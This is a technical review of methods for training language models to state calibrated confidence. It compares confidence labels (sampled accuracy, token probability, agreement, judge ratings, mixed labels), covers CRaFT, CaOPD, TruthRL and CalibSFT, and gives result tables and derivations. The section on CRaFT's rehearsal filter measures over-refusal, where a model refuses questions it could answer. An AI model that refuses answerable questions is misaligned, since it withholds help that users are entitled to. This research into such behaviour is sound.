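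On TriviaQA, 12% of the questions below 0.5 improved after rehearsal on 1,000 examples, and sampling noise could explain all of that improvement. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly stays at 5%, a second set of ten samples will contain more correct answers than the first 27% of the time. Rehearsal on 8,000 examples raised the share to 22%, so the longer training probably changed some answers.

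The paper is also inconsistent about questions whose accuracy did not change. A diagram excludes only questions whose accuracy rose, but the printed algorithm keeps only those whose accuracy fell. If followed literally, the algorithm would drop every TriviaQA question with no right answers in the first ten samples, because its accuracy can't fall any further. Those questions are the clearest cases for refusal, so the diagram's rule is more sensible.

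### Whether the rehearsal step reduces over-refusal

CRaFT scored higher than an ordinary accuracy threshold in all eight tests. On the paper's measure, random refusal scores zero. The table separates the two filters, giving the percentage of questions refused and then the score. The models were trained on MMLU or TriviaQA, so ARC and Natural Questions test them on unfamiliar questions.

| Model and questions | Threshold only | With rehearsal filter | With certainty filter | With both |
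|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 16 / 11.3 | 30 / 11.5 | 29 / 13.0 | 20 / 12.5 |
| Llama 2, ARC | 6 / 11.1 | 15 / 13.9 | 16 / 13.5 | 9 / 12.6 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 40 / 19.7 | 46 / 20.1 | 34 / 21.1 | 49 / 23.3 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 56 / 4.7 | 63 / 5.4 | 40 / 5.2 | 62 / 6.5 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 15 / 20.4 | 20 / 25.0 | 27 / 27.2 | 37 / 34.0 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 4 / 12.2 | 5 / 6.5 | 9 / 13.9 | 13 / 21.4 |
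| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 41 / 18.8 | 46 / 20.5 | 33 / 12.8 | 46 / 21.5 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 57 / −0.1 | 61 / −0.1 | 36 / −5.8 | 54 / 0.4 |

Adding the rehearsal filter to the certainty filter raised the score in six of the eight tests and slightly lowered it in the other two. The rehearsal filter was meant to stop models from refusing questions they could answer, but in those six tests it made them refuse more. The share of right answers fell in all six, and the score rose because the share of wrong answers fell further. Without the certainty filter, the rehearsal filter lowered the share of right answers in all eight tests.

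A likely reason is that the training data kept a fixed ratio of four refusals to each answer, so every refusal example removed was replaced by another. The replacements may have been clearer examples of questions the model couldn't answer, which would help it avoid mistakes. Zhu and colleagues could have tested whether stale labels cause over-refusal by letting the number of refusals fall as they removed examples.

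The gains for Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions also depend on the number of rehearsal examples. With both filters, its MMLU score was 27.7 after rehearsal on 200 examples, 28.4 on 500, 34.0 on 1,000 and 31.2 on 1,629. With the certainty filter alone, the score was 27.2. On ARC, the 7.5-point advantage at 1,000 examples disappeared at 500 and 1,629. Llama 2's TriviaQA scores varied less, staying between 23.2 and 23.9 at every size tested.

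### Larger changes during training

Labels can go stale much faster when training also aims to improve the answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, which trains a model to imitate the token probabilities it would give if it could see extra information, such as a correct solution. One version raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions from 31.0% to 80.6%. Confidence labels based on the original model's sampled accuracies would have been about 50 points too low by the end.

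In practice, the trained model made the opposite error and was overconfident. It had learned to imitate the near-certainty of a model that could see the solution, without seeing the solution itself. Its average confidence was 93.5%, about 13 points above its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CaOPD, replaces the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on eight newly sampled answers, and it keeps sampling from the updated weights as training continues. The resulting model was 80.3% accurate, with an average confidence of 77.0%. With another form of distillation, accuracy was 50.0% and average confidence 38.2%. Labels that lag behind an improving model would leave confidence below accuracy, but so would the difference in temperature, because the team sampled the labels at 1.0 and tested at 0.6. Lag can't explain all the miscalibration, since another model, Olmo 3 7B, remained overconfident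 by 8 to 23 points on chemistry and tool use.

Zhang and colleagues say that labels from an old version of the model would quickly become wrong, but they don't compare fresh labels with fixed ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *TruthRL*. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In a variant, they first drew 256 answers to each question and labeled the question unknown if none was right. For those questions, refusing earned 1 and any other response earned −1, even if the model had since learned the answer.

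Adding these fixed labels lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score over four datasets from 25.6 to 23.2. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model's knowledge changed. The higher reward for refusing could also be responsible, because giving every refusal a reward of 0.5 lowered the score on one dataset from 37.2 to 34.7. Even stale labels can be better than no encouragement to refuse. When the basic reward treated refusals as wrong answers, adding fixed labels raised the average from 4.5 to 11.7.

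Other recent measurements show that fine-tuning disrupts confidence, but they don't isolate the effect of stale labels. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of stated confidence by 14.7 points in one setting, and that adjusting the learning rate limited the worsening to 9.1 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several confidence scores through ten passes of training. A measure of how well they identified poor outputs fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, so a team that checks its model after two passes can't assume the result still holds if it releases the model after three.

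### Keeping the answers fixed

The surest remedy is to keep the original model for answering and train something else to score its answers. APRICOT trains a separate small model, and EliCal keeps the language model's own weights frozen. *Activated LoRA* (2025) uses an adapter, a small set of added weights, that switches on after the base model has answered. The adapter reuses the computation stored for the question and answer, so the extra step takes less computation. In tests on an IBM Granite model, it predicted certainty about as well as an ordinary adapter.

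The labels stay valid because the answers come from the same model that the researchers sampled. But the system needs an extra component, and the score applies only to that model's answers. If the developer updates the model, the labels will be out of date again.

Computing the loss only on confidence tokens is simpler, because one model can still both answer questions and state its confidence. The loss no longer directly trains the model to give different answers, but the shared weights still change. After such training, Jang and colleagues' Llama wrote longer responses and checked its work more often, so its accuracy may have changed too.

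If the loss does cover the answers, the choice of training answers affects whether the model learns to answer differently. A model's own samples at temperature 1 already follow its probabilities, so training on all of them doesn't, on average, push it towards different answers, at least at first. Keeping only the right answers or the most common ones does. Xi and colleagues trained on the model's own responses and replaced only the confidence numbers. In one example, the model wrongly answered "York" instead of "Glasgow", and they kept the answer but changed its confidence from 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and at the end. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and filtered the responses for consistency, so training probably still pushed the model somewhat towards different answers.

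### Updating the labels

Researchers can also sample new answers after a first round of fine-tuning, rebuild the labels and train once more. If the second round changes the model less than the first did, the new labels will be closer to its final accuracy. The drawback is the amount of sampling. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million responses to sort their questions once, and relabeling all of them would double that. A smaller random sample of questions might be enough for the second round.

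Reinforcement learning keeps the target up to date because it compares each stated confidence with whether the answer the model just gave was correct. Training confidence this way may reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 74.5% accuracy, while two versions that also rewarded calibration reached 65.8% and 61.6%. But *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports fewer overconfident errors with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

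The two kinds of training can also work in sequence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on constructed labels before reinforcement learning, mainly so that the models would try a wider range of confidence values. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, without lowering accuracy. The initial labels may matter less here, because reinforcement learning on later outcomes can correct what the model learned from them, but the researchers didn't vary how stale the labels were.

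| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it helps with stale labels |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original model's answers | Extra component; answers can't improve | Prevents the problem by design |
| Loss on confidence tokens only | Very little | Plausible, not tested |
| Rehearsal filter | Extra training run and second round of sampling | Tested; better scores but usually more refusals |
| Relabel during or after training | Repeated sampling and marking | Used in CaOPD, not compared with fixed labels |
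| Reinforcement learning | More computation; sometimes lower accuracy | Indirect, from the fixed labels in *TruthRL* |

A direct test would take a model that has already been through one round of fine-tuning and fine-tune two copies of it on the same questions and answers, with the same loss. One copy would get labels from the original model, and the other would get labels from the model after the first round. Any difference in calibration would then come from the age of the labels.

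Developers can check for the problem without running that experiment. By grading 400 new answers from the fine-tuned model, they can estimate its average accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a seven-point gap. They can then correct the confidence scale with a regression. But if accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, they will need new labels and more training to repair the ranking.

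## Five label constructions compared on the same data

Comparing results across papers is a poor way to judge which labels work best, because the papers also differ in models, questions and losses. Wang and colleagues kept most of these constant and varied the labels. They ran the comparison while developing CalibSFT, a method that fine-tunes a model on constructed labels to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They designed one of the five label constructions themselves and chose all the settings.

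### The training data and the labels

The model was Qwen3-8B, and the questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The team sampled ten responses to each question and picked 300 questions at each sampled accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, for a total of 2,700. From each question they kept one right response and one wrong one, then labeled these responses in five ways:

- Sampled accuracy, which is the same for both responses to a question.
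- Token probability, following a 2024 method called UaIT. The label is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its response.
- Agreement, following SaySelf. The label is the share of the ten responses in the same embedding group.
- A judge model's rating from 0 to 10, following LoVeC, divided by ten.
- A mixed label, which is the average of the question's sampled accuracy and the correctness of this response (1 or 0).

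For a response of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the UaIT label would be 0.52. But a worked solution can have thousands of tokens, most of them easy to predict, so one doubtful step barely changes the label. All UaIT labels in this experiment were above 0.6, and 91% were between 0.7 and 0.9, although half the responses were wrong.

The table gives average results on eight sets of mathematics questions. From here on, AUROC, Brier score and ECE are all multiplied by 100.

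| Training labels | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.90 | 33.20 |
| Sampled accuracy | 73.46 | 19.15 |
| Token probability (UaIT) | 74.72 | 24.24 |
| Agreement (SaySelf) | 57.69 | 39.38 |
| Judge rating (LoVeC) | 71.11 | 32.32 |
| Mixed label | 79.68 | 17.74 |

The mixed label gave the best Brier score and the best AUROC. Sampled accuracy nearly matched its Brier score but hardly improved on the original model's AUROC, so the mixed label's clearest advantage is in discrimination.

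### How fair the comparison is

The result for agreement is weak evidence about agreement labels in general. Wang and colleagues used ten responses per question instead of Xu and colleagues' 100, a different embedding model, a similarity threshold of 0.98 instead of 0.9, and no reinforcement learning.

The published distribution of labels shows that the grouping often failed. About 3% of the agreement labels were 100%, meaning all ten responses fell into one group, although every question had at least one wrong response. Another 22% were 10%, meaning a right response was alone in its group, although only 11% of the questions had a single right response. The embeddings represented whole responses, so two solutions with the same final answer could fall into different groups because their reasoning differed. Comparing the final answers would have been easy in mathematics and would have given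 a much fairer test.

The agreement model also trained for 40 steps instead of 80, but it used only right responses and so had half as much data. The difference in steps matters less because every model made about four passes over its examples.

The judge's ratings separated right from wrong training responses with an AUROC of only 75.40. This judge rated mathematical reasoning, and the description of its rubric mentions no reference answer, whereas LoVeC's judge rated factual sentences with the help of retrieved evidence. Sampled accuracy and the mixed label came from an automatic check against the answer key.

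The most informative comparison is therefore between sampled accuracy and the mixed label, which use the same marks. In a separate experiment, the team trained on sampled accuracy again and got an AUROC of 73.29 and a Brier score of 19.90, which differ from the first run by 0.2 and 0.75 points. If runs typically vary this much, the mixed label's six-point lead in AUROC is real, but its 1.4-point lead in Brier score could be partly luck.

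Wang and colleagues also scored the labels themselves as if they were stated confidence, and argue that better labels lead to better models. The mixed label had a perfect AUROC of 100 and a Brier score of 7.92, but a good score was guaranteed because the label contains the outcome it is scored against. Plain right-or-wrong labels would have had an AUROC of 100 and a Brier score of 0, yet they trained a much worse model.

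The UaIT labels show the opposite mismatch. Their AUROC was only 52.05 on the training responses, but the model trained on them reached 74.72 on the tests. The training set contains one right and one wrong response to every question, so giving hard questions lower labels doesn't raise AUROC there. Hard questions have more wrong answers in the tests, so a model can raise its AUROC by stating lower confidence on them.

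### Why the mixed label has the right average

Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, S its sampled accuracy, Z the correctness of one response, and λ the weight on sampled accuracy. The label is:

mixed label = λS + (1 − λ)Z

The average of Z over many responses is p, by definition. S is an average of such outcomes, so its average is also p. The average label is therefore λp + (1 − λ)p = p for any weight λ.

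In the ten-sample example with λ = 0.5, the average label is (3 × 0.65 + 7 × 0.15)/10 = 0.30, which equals the sampled accuracy.

The weight changes how much the labels vary around that average. With n samples per question, the variance is:

label variance = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − λ)²(1 − 1/n)]

At λ = 0.5 with ten samples, the variance of the mixed labels is 32.5% of the variance of right-or-wrong labels. With fifty samples, it is 26.5%. Most of the reduction comes from the mixing, so extra samples lower the variance only a little more.

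The proof covers only a model that can't tell right answers to a question from wrong ones. If a model could always recognise Canberra as correct, its ideal confidence in that answer would be 100%, but the model would still learn to say 65% from these labels. The better a model becomes at recognising its right answers, the more underconfident these labels make it about them.

### Choosing the weight

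The team trained models with five weights on the same 2,700 questions, then tested the models on the eight mathematics sets and on eight sets from other subjects, mostly factual questions.

| Weight on sampled accuracy (λ) | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other | Brier, mathematics | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong labels) | 68.10 | 59.20 | 32.49 | 38.92 |
| 0.25 | 78.02 | 66.88 | 18.83 | 29.94 |
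| 0.5 | 79.68 | 67.81 | 17.74 | 30.82 |
| 0.75 | 75.93 | 65.82 | 20.00 | 28.37 |
| 1 (sampled accuracy) | 73.29 | 57.22 | 19.90 | 35.72 |

At λ = 0, a model trained with cross-entropy learns to write only 0% or 100%. If a kind of answer is right 70% of the time, the model would write "100%" about 80% of the time at the test temperature of 0.6, and "0%" otherwise. Its expected Brier score would be about 38, compared with 21 for always writing "70%". Mixing brings the two possible labels closer together, so writing the wrong one raises the Brier score less.

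At λ = 1, the labels are less noisy, but like Jang and colleagues' labels, they don't train the model to look for mistakes in its own work.

Between these extremes, the weight affects how labels compare across questions. A right answer to a hard question with sampled accuracy h gets λh + (1 − λ), and a wrong answer to an easy question with sampled accuracy e gets λe. The right answer has the higher label if:

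1 − λ > λ(e − h)

The difference e − h is always below 1, so the condition holds for every pair of questions when λ is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, a large enough difference can reverse the order. At λ = 0.75, a right answer to a question with 10% accuracy gets 32.5%, while a wrong answer to one with 90% accuracy gets 67.5%. So 0.5 is the largest weight that keeps every right answer's label above every wrong one's, whatever the accuracies. (In this dataset, where the difference is never more than 0.8, any weight below about 0.56 would do.)

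This rule explains why AUROC might drop at values above 0.5, but not why 0.5 beats 0.25 or 0, which keep the same order. The lower variance of the labels explains that better. The choice of 0.5 also depends partly on scores from the method's evaluation benchmarks. On other subjects, 0.75 gave the best Brier score.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

The proof assumes that right and wrong responses appear in the training data as often as the model produces them. Keeping one of each breaks that assumption. For the Australian question, one Canberra at 0.65 and one Sydney at 0.15 average 0.40 instead of 0.30. In general, the average label in such data is:

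λ × sampled accuracy + (1 − λ)/2

With λ = 0.5, questions the model gets right 10% of the time have an average label of 30%, and those it gets right 90% of the time have an average label of 70%. With λ = 0, the average is 50% for every question. Sampled accuracy is the only label in the sweep whose average stays correct. The experiment therefore puts right-or-wrong labels at a disadvantage they would not have in ordinary data.

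Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on this point in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They had already used the same formula as a reinforcement learning target, measuring sampled accuracy over the model's eight latest responses to each question. They also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, but kept the natural proportions of right and wrong responses. Average ECE on five mathematics sets was 13.8 at λ = 0, 13.0 at 0.25, 12.8 at 0.5, 16.7 at 0.75 and 20.9 at 1.

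Both teams got their best results on mathematics with a weight of 0.5, but right-or-wrong labels came close in one experiment and did very badly in the other. The artificial balance of right and wrong responses probably accounts for some of that difference. The losses may account for more, since Ma and colleagues did not use cross-entropy. Their reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so the average reward is highest when the model states the median target, not the mean. For the Australian question, seven of the ten targets are 15%, so the best reply under this reward is 15%, not 30%. The proof about averages therefore doesn't apply to their version, even though the same weight worked well.

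The high error at λ = 1 came from the harder questions. On MATH-500, where the model was right about 90% of the time, sampled accuracy alone gave an ECE of 3.8, slightly better than the mixture's 4.9. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), sampled accuracy alone gave 43.3 and the mixture gave 13.0.

### Learning confidence from mistakes without copying them

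CalibSFT computes its loss on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses. It averages the loss over the confidence tokens and over the reasoning and answer tokens separately, then weights the two averages equally. If it averaged over all tokens together, four tokens of confidence in a solution with 2,000 tokens of reasoning would get only 0.2% of the weight.

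Wang and colleagues tested these choices using their full training set of 34,900 responses. The table gives averages over the eight mathematics sets, where the original model's accuracy was 59.3%.

| Reasoning learned from | Confidence learned from | Parts weighted equally | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All responses | n/a | 43.6% | 74.62 | 17.43 |
| All responses | All responses | No | 58.5% | 61.66 | 27.65 |
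| All responses | All responses | Yes | 58.5% | 76.67 | 16.87 |
| Right responses | Right responses | Yes | 59.9% | 77.58 | 16.98 |
| Right responses | All responses | Yes | 58.5% | 79.93 | 14.23 |

Equal weighting produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC of the model's confidence by 15 points. Excluding wrong reasoning added another three points but didn't change accuracy, so the experiment provides no evidence that imitating the wrong solutions would have made the model worse at mathematics.

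The model in the first row was trained with the loss computed only on confidence tokens, as Jang and colleagues did. Its accuracy fell by almost 16 points, even though that loss never rewards a different answer. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Changes to the shared weights must have disturbed the model's reasoning or its answer format, and some training on correct responses was enough to prevent this. It is worth checking accuracy after training with a confidence-only loss.

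The model trained only on right responses did surprisingly well, with an AUROC only 2.4 points below that of the full method. Its training data contained no mistakes, and no low labels either, because mixed labels for right responses are all above 50%. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from recognising hard questions. This result also suggests that the lack of wrong responses was not the main reason the agreement labels did so badly.

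### Spreading the labels across the scale

The full method samples 50 responses per question and includes questions that the model always or never gets right. As in Cacioli's data, the labels cluster at the ends of the scale. To spread them out, CalibSFT draws 349 responses for each of 100 possible label values.

Training on the balanced set cut the share of stated confidence at the extremes from 75.56% to 14.49%. The table shows the other effects. The effective number of values is how many values would give the same spread if the model used each one equally often.

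| Training set | Effective number of values | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 3.3 | 81.74 | 16.64 | 16.41 |
| Balanced | 29.9 | 79.92 | 17.30 | 14.23 |

Balancing gave the model a much wider range of confidence values and a somewhat lower ECE, but slightly worse AUROC and Brier scores. These figures would make it hard to justify balancing as a final training step. Its purpose is to help later reinforcement learning, during which the model learns slowly about confidence values it rarely writes. That reasoning is plausible, but the team reports no reinforcement learning from the unbalanced model for comparison.

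Balancing also distorts the average labels, just as keeping one right and one wrong response does. With 50 samples and equal weights, only questions with 30% accuracy can produce labels of 65%, for right answers, and 15%, for wrong ones. The balanced set contains 349 of each, although the model produced more than twice as many wrong answers to these questions as right ones. Their average label is therefore 40%, ten points too high. For questions with 95% accuracy, the average is 72.5%, more than 20 points too low.

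This probably helps explain the method's worst result. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time both before and after CalibSFT, but its ECE rose from 3.35 to 30.61. Since a model this accurate has little room for overconfidence, its average stated confidence after training must have been roughly 65%. A similar problem appeared on DROP, a set of reading questions that the model got right about 80% of the time, where its Brier score rose from 18.22 to 33.30.

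Average AUROC outside mathematics fell from 65.71 to 61.20. The largest falls were on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA (from 75.80 to 64.10) and PopQA (from 74.94 to 64.33). On a set of reasoning puzzles, AUROC rose from 61.81 to 69.92. Signs of difficulty learned from mathematics seem to carry over to other reasoning tasks but not to recalling facts.

The smaller run with 2,700 questions avoided this loss. Its AUROC on other subjects was 67.81, slightly above the original model's, and its results on mathematics nearly matched the full method's. It trained for 80 steps instead of 180 and included no questions that the model always or never got right. Either difference could explain why it avoided the loss, so a team that plans to stop after fine-tuning should try a shorter run first.

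### What reinforcement learning added

Wang and colleagues then applied five reinforcement learning methods to the original model and to the CalibSFT model. The table shows the results for RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

| Training | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 71.90 | 34.36 | 65.71 | 46.94 |
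| CalibSFT only | 30.61 | 79.93 | 14.23 | 61.20 | 25.49 |
| RLCR only | 5.64 | 82.36 | 14.46 | 69.38 | 31.17 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 2.81 | 86.32 | 8.59 | 71.31 | 18.20 |

Reinforcement learning repaired both kinds of damage, and combining the two steps beat either step alone on every measure. When the team repeated the RLCR comparison with three random seeds, the differences were much larger than the variation between runs. If a user wanted the model to answer only when it was confident enough to keep errors below 10%, with a statistical guarantee, the RLCR model could answer 31.4% of the mathematics questions, and the model with both kinds of training could answer 62.6%.

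Whether starting from CalibSFT lowers ECE depends on the reinforcement learning method. With Bani-Harouni and colleagues' logarithmic reward, ECE on GSM8K was still 17.69 when training started from CalibSFT, compared with 16.31 without it. Across all five methods and 16 test sets, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases.

These gains don't show that the mixed label is the best preparation for reinforcement learning, because none of the other four labels went through this second stage. Some of the benefit could also come from the extra training on correct solutions. A control with shuffled confidence labels would have measured that.

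### The cost of sampling

Sampling 50 responses to each of 36,915 questions took about 147 GPU-hours, while sampling ten per question took about 32. The paper emphasises that fine-tuning needs only 8.8 GPU-hours, or 6.9% of the 127 that RLCR needs, but the 8.8 excludes sampling. With 50 samples per question included, CalibSFT takes more computation than the reinforcement learning it prepares the model for. A team can reuse the samples for several methods as long as the model and prompt format stay the same.

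The balanced set also uses 34,900 of the 1.85 million responses, less than 2%, because the rarest label value limits how many responses the set can include for every other value.

Before reinforcement learning, the run with ten samples per question had an AUROC of 79.68 and a Brier score of 17.74 on mathematics, compared with 79.93 and 17.30 for the full method with 50. The extra samples may help more after reinforcement learning, because they allow a finer scale for the labels. When the team rounded the full method's labels to steps of five percentage points, the finest scale ten samples allow at λ = 0.5, ECE on mathematics after RLCR was 12.13 instead of 8.59. AUROC hardly changed, at 86.05 and 86.32.
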